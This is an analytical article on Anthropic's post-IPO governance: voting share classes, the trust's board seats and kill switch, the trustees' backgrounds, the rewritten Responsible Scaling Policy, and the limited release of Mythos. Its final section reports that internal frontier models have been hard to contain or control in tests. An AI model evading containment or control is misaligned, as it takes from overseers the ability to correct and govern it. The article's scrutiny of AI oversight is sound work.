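Two of the largest outside investors have given up their votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. Google and six chip and technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought more Class N shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering. Members of the public can buy voting shares, but Lichtenberg reports that, according to the prospectus, they will generally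 be unable to affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

The founders vote their single share as a group. If most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. This would make it hard for a hostile buyer to replace many directors at once.

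With the listing, investors lost the seat that Anthropic had created for them in 2023. As late as October 2026, holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, and ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei. All three seats now depend on the general vote, in which the founders alone have a majority. Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special voting rights, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, so investors presumably valued a share of the profits more than the seat.

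### The trust needs all four of its directors

When every seat is filled, the trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board by four to three. They could refuse a budget, order a delay or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They could not remove him from the board, though, because the founders elect him as a director.

In October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors in the trust's seats (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and Razavi). Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had a second vote to break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

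| Situation | Trust's directors | Other directors | Who prevails if each side votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| One trust seat empty, as in October 2026 | 3 | 3 | The chief executive, who breaks the tie |
| All seats filled, but one trust director sides with management | 3 | 4 | Management |

The tie-breaking rule may not have survived the listing. Without it, a tied proposal would fail, which would still favour management in most arguments about safety. A tie would block anything that needs the board's approval, but if management can release a model on its own authority, directors who object would need a majority, and three votes out of six are not enough. A motion to dismiss Amodei would also fail on a tie. His conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking the tie, but the motion would still be one vote short unless he stayed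 out of the meeting.

Even with a full board, the trust needs all four of its directors to stand firm to win a vote against management. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each has an 80% chance of doing so in a serious dispute, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%. These directors are busy and depend on management for most of what they know, and any one of them might honestly disagree with the other three.

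Unlike most shareholders, the trust can remove a director who gives in too easily and appoint another without waiting for an annual meeting. It could also have ended the tie in October by filling its empty seat.

However, Zinner reports that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. The board's nominating committee can reportedly put the trust's choice of this director, or its decision to remove them, to a vote of the employees. If the employees rejected the trust's candidate, the seat could stay empty and the board would be tied. If they rejected a removal, the director could stay on against the trust's wishes. The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven votes.

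Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Listed companies normally need a committee of independent directors for this work, but Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", where a single holder controls the election of most directors. KSL explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can challenge one of the trust's appointments.

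Employee votes could help or hurt the trust. Anthropic's staff might side with the Amodeis, whom many of them joined the company to work with, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. But they could also vote to protect a cautious director whom the founders want removed, as long as the trust wanted to keep that director too.

### What became of the kill switch?

The 2023 design included a way to undo the trust. Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company calls this a failsafe, while critics call it a kill switch. The reported threshold was 85%, but Anthropic did not publish the agreement containing the rules, so outsiders could not check how easily a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, might reach it.

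The agreement stayed secret for about three years. On October 7, 2026, loops reported finding nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the override provision must be in the unpublished agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement on October 26 as an exhibit to its prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* by Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards.

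Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The vote over the designated director may be one way to do this. If so, the power to restrain the trustees has moved from investors towards people who work or used to work at the company.

The 85% threshold may no longer apply after the listing, but if it does, the new share classes have changed who could meet it. Suppose first that it applies to all general votes. The founders have 50.1% and would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. Outside investors have at most 49.9%, so they could not reach 85% without the founders.

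Now suppose it applies only to Class A shares. The founders own about 240 million of these each, or 1.68 billion in total. That is roughly 14% of the class, and blocking the change would take just over 15%. A few loyal employees with shares could make up the difference. In both cases, Amazon and Google would presumably have no vote, so a rule meant to protect investors from the trustees would work only when the founders wanted it to.

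The founders could lose some of this blocking power as they give shares away. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all did so, they would keep about 3% of Class A, but their 50.1% of the general vote would not change.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission gets hold of the trust's share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This offers little protection because Delaware law leaves directors so much discretion.

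### Who can hold the trustees to their purpose?

Investors who think the trustees are breaking the trust agreement will find it extremely hard to enforce. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year before suing, and keep that much until the case ends. Neither the founders' special share nor any shares owned by trustees count towards the total. Anthropic's stock was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83 a share, and Class A makes up at most about two-thirds of it, so a tenth of Class A would have cost up to $100 billion. By contrast, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue Anthropic's directors over the balance between profit and purpose.

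The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' joint company have their own rights to enforce the agreement. Sharma does not list the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, among those who can enforce it. If the trustees stopped caring about safety, the founders would be best placed to sue them, even though the trust is supposed to be able to overrule the founders.

Public pressure might matter more than lawsuits. The four trustees have reputations to protect, and they now choose most of the directors of a very famous company under rules that anyone can read. But a trustee who asks no hard questions during a quiet year faces no election by outsiders and almost no legal risk.

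### The trust was slow to fill its seats

An early version of the trust appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. Its first director was due in 2023, but that director, Kreps, joined in 2024. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only when Narasimhan joined in April 2026, within the promised four years, and Kreps left the next month. Directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks in the three years up to October 2026.

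The delay may not have done any harm, since nobody has pointed to a vote that the missing directors would have changed. But the trustees left a seat empty for five months before the largest change in Anthropic's ownership, which suggests they did not think they might need their majority at short notice. They may also have struggled to find a suitable candidate, who would have to understand AI, have no conflict of interest and be willing to confront the founders. Most people who understand AI well enough work for a competitor, a supplier or a customer.

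After Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, two of its five seats were empty. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Christopher Stubbs filled one of them in October, about a month before the listing.

### From AI safety to public policy

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. One of them, Paul Christiano, was a leading researcher on AI alignment and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research organisation that works on national security. The other three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, ran organisations concerned with global health, development or effective altruism. So even the original trust had only one specialist in making AI systems safe.

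Of the five, only Shah was still a trustee in late 2026. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members have made their names in public policy or science:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy
- Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis
- Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and who advises the US government on defence and technology

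The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four trustees or the directors they chose has made a career in it. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the Trump White House and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

This matters less if the trustees only have to choose good directors. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it pointed to his record in a financial crisis. Someone who has run an institution under that kind of pressure may be better than an engineer at resisting a popular chief executive. Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument about test results. Narasimhan has experience deciding whether a risky product is ready, and Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. But before drug companies can sell anything, they must also satisfy a government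 regulator whose staff can read the data themselves, and the trust has nothing comparable.

Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee. Anthropic says they do this "in consultation with Anthropic". Terms last one year, with no limit on renewals, so a trustee could be out within a year or stay for decades, depending on how well they get on with the other trustees.

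Cuéllar's departure raises another question about independence, because he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He is a former justice of California's Supreme Court who had co-led a state working group on frontier AI, according to Anthropic. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee. Still, a rule against trustees owning Anthropic stock does much less good if they can hope for a senior position there, which is likely to come with a lot of stock. Many governments make officials wait before they join a company they have supervised. A similar waiting period for trustees would be a simple improvement.

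### The policy that no longer promises a pause

The trust's clearest chance to defend a costly promise came before its directors had a majority on the board. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. According to the original text, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models get ahead of the safeguards. A critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

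In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. The trust could not have blocked this through the board, since Narasimhan had not yet joined. It could have tried to persuade the other directors, replaced any of its own appointees who disagreed with it, or objected in public. A public objection would have been the strongest evidence so far that the trust was independent of management.

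One reasonable defence of the change is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful company may simply take the lead. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The trustees may have found this argument convincing. But when a company relaxes a rule just as it becomes burdensome, outsiders can't tell whether its trustees were convinced or had no influence.

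The current policy leaves most decisions to management. Before a release, staff analyse what the model could do, including whether it would help people attack computer systems. The company also produces Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the assessment and the resulting plans are good enough. A safety and risk committee helps the board oversee this work. The trust appointed both committee members, Narasimhan and Liddell.

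The trustees themselves get a vote in one situation. Sharma explains that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little risk to what other companies' AI already poses. This is a real power, and it applies to the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use. But it comes from Anthropic's own policy, which the company has already shown it will rewrite.

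### Did trustees hold back Mythos?

The trust most plausibly influenced the release of Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. Trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release. Holding back its strongest model cost Anthropic some sales, and the decision involved the kind of extreme risk that the trust was designed to consider.

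But Anthropic's managers had many reasons of their own to be careful with a model that could help criminals break into banks, so the trustees affected the release only if managers had planned a wider one or were divided. The report still suggests that trustees heard about a major release early enough to comment on it, a chance OpenAI's directors did not have with ChatGPT in 2022.

The trust is also supposed to work through advice most of the time. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or the company's strategy. They can only choose directors and talk to people. A chief executive has some reason to listen to people who can replace most of the board, even if nobody mentions that power.

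### A workable guardian or a weak one?

Morley and the trust's other designers argue that public benefit status alone only permits directors to care about the public's safety, while the trust also gives them a reason to, because they now answer to somebody who represents the public. The designers also thought that nobody was likely to get such an unusual structure right at the first attempt, so they wanted a gradual start and a failsafe. Their argument is sensible, but they were hardly neutral. Two of the lawyers Anthropic thanked for helping with the design, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, came from Wilson Sonsini, the firm that later worked on the company's stock market listing.

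Jesse Fried objected to the guardians at Ben & Jerry's partly because they "couldn't easily be removed" (Fortune, 2026). He thinks the kill switch makes Anthropic's version workable.

The listing has weakened this argument. If outside investors can no longer use the switch without the founders, it protects them only when the founders' interests match theirs. Those interests do match to some extent, since each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price and would still be worth about $4 billion after the promised donations. But the founders could also leave a wasteful trust in place because it made the company look responsible, which would cost investors money, or threaten to remove a strict one because it annoyed them, which would harm the public.

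Other critics think the trust will do too little. Mowshowitz calls it a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. He seems to mean that it is better suited to keeping a company honest and well run than to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build. Its members' backgrounds support this view. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help the mission or make the trustees less independent.

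Choosing trustees to address one of these criticisms can make another worse. A trust with four alignment researchers on it would understand the technology better, but it might share the founders' assumptions and friends, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's early overseers often did. A former central banker has fewer such ties but knows less about the technology. The simplest fix would be to let the trustees hire their own technical staff, with access to unreleased models. That would cost Anthropic almost nothing and make it harder for management to win an argument just by knowing more.

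### Models that staff consider too dangerous to release

The trust may soon face a much harder decision than the one over Mythos. On November 24, 2026, five days after the listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

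Anthropic can afford a 90-day delay, the length Sharma suggests boards ask their finance chief to cost. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing power, fall due in the year after September 2026, or about $17 billion every 90 days. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares. That would cover these commitments for more than a year even if Anthropic earned nothing, though it would also have to pay salaries and other costs. A longer pause would be harder, because commitments for later years bring the total to roughly $900 billion.

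Suppliers might object before shareholders did. Five of the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. They have no general votes, but their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner stresses that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these contractual rights to pressure the company. Microsoft helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, although it had no vote there either.

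The trust might have more support from staff than OpenAI's directors did. If Anthropic's staff are as worried as Axios reports, many of them might back a pause, and the founders would find it hard to overrule the trust without their support. But the staff also own shares that a long pause could make much less valuable, so they might not vote for one despite their private doubts.

A Risk Report could give the first sign of whether the trust matters. If management wants to go ahead with a dangerous model because rivals have one just as dangerous, the trustees will have to approve or reject the report. But management writes the report, and it can avoid that vote by arguing that the model is safe enough regardless of what rivals do.
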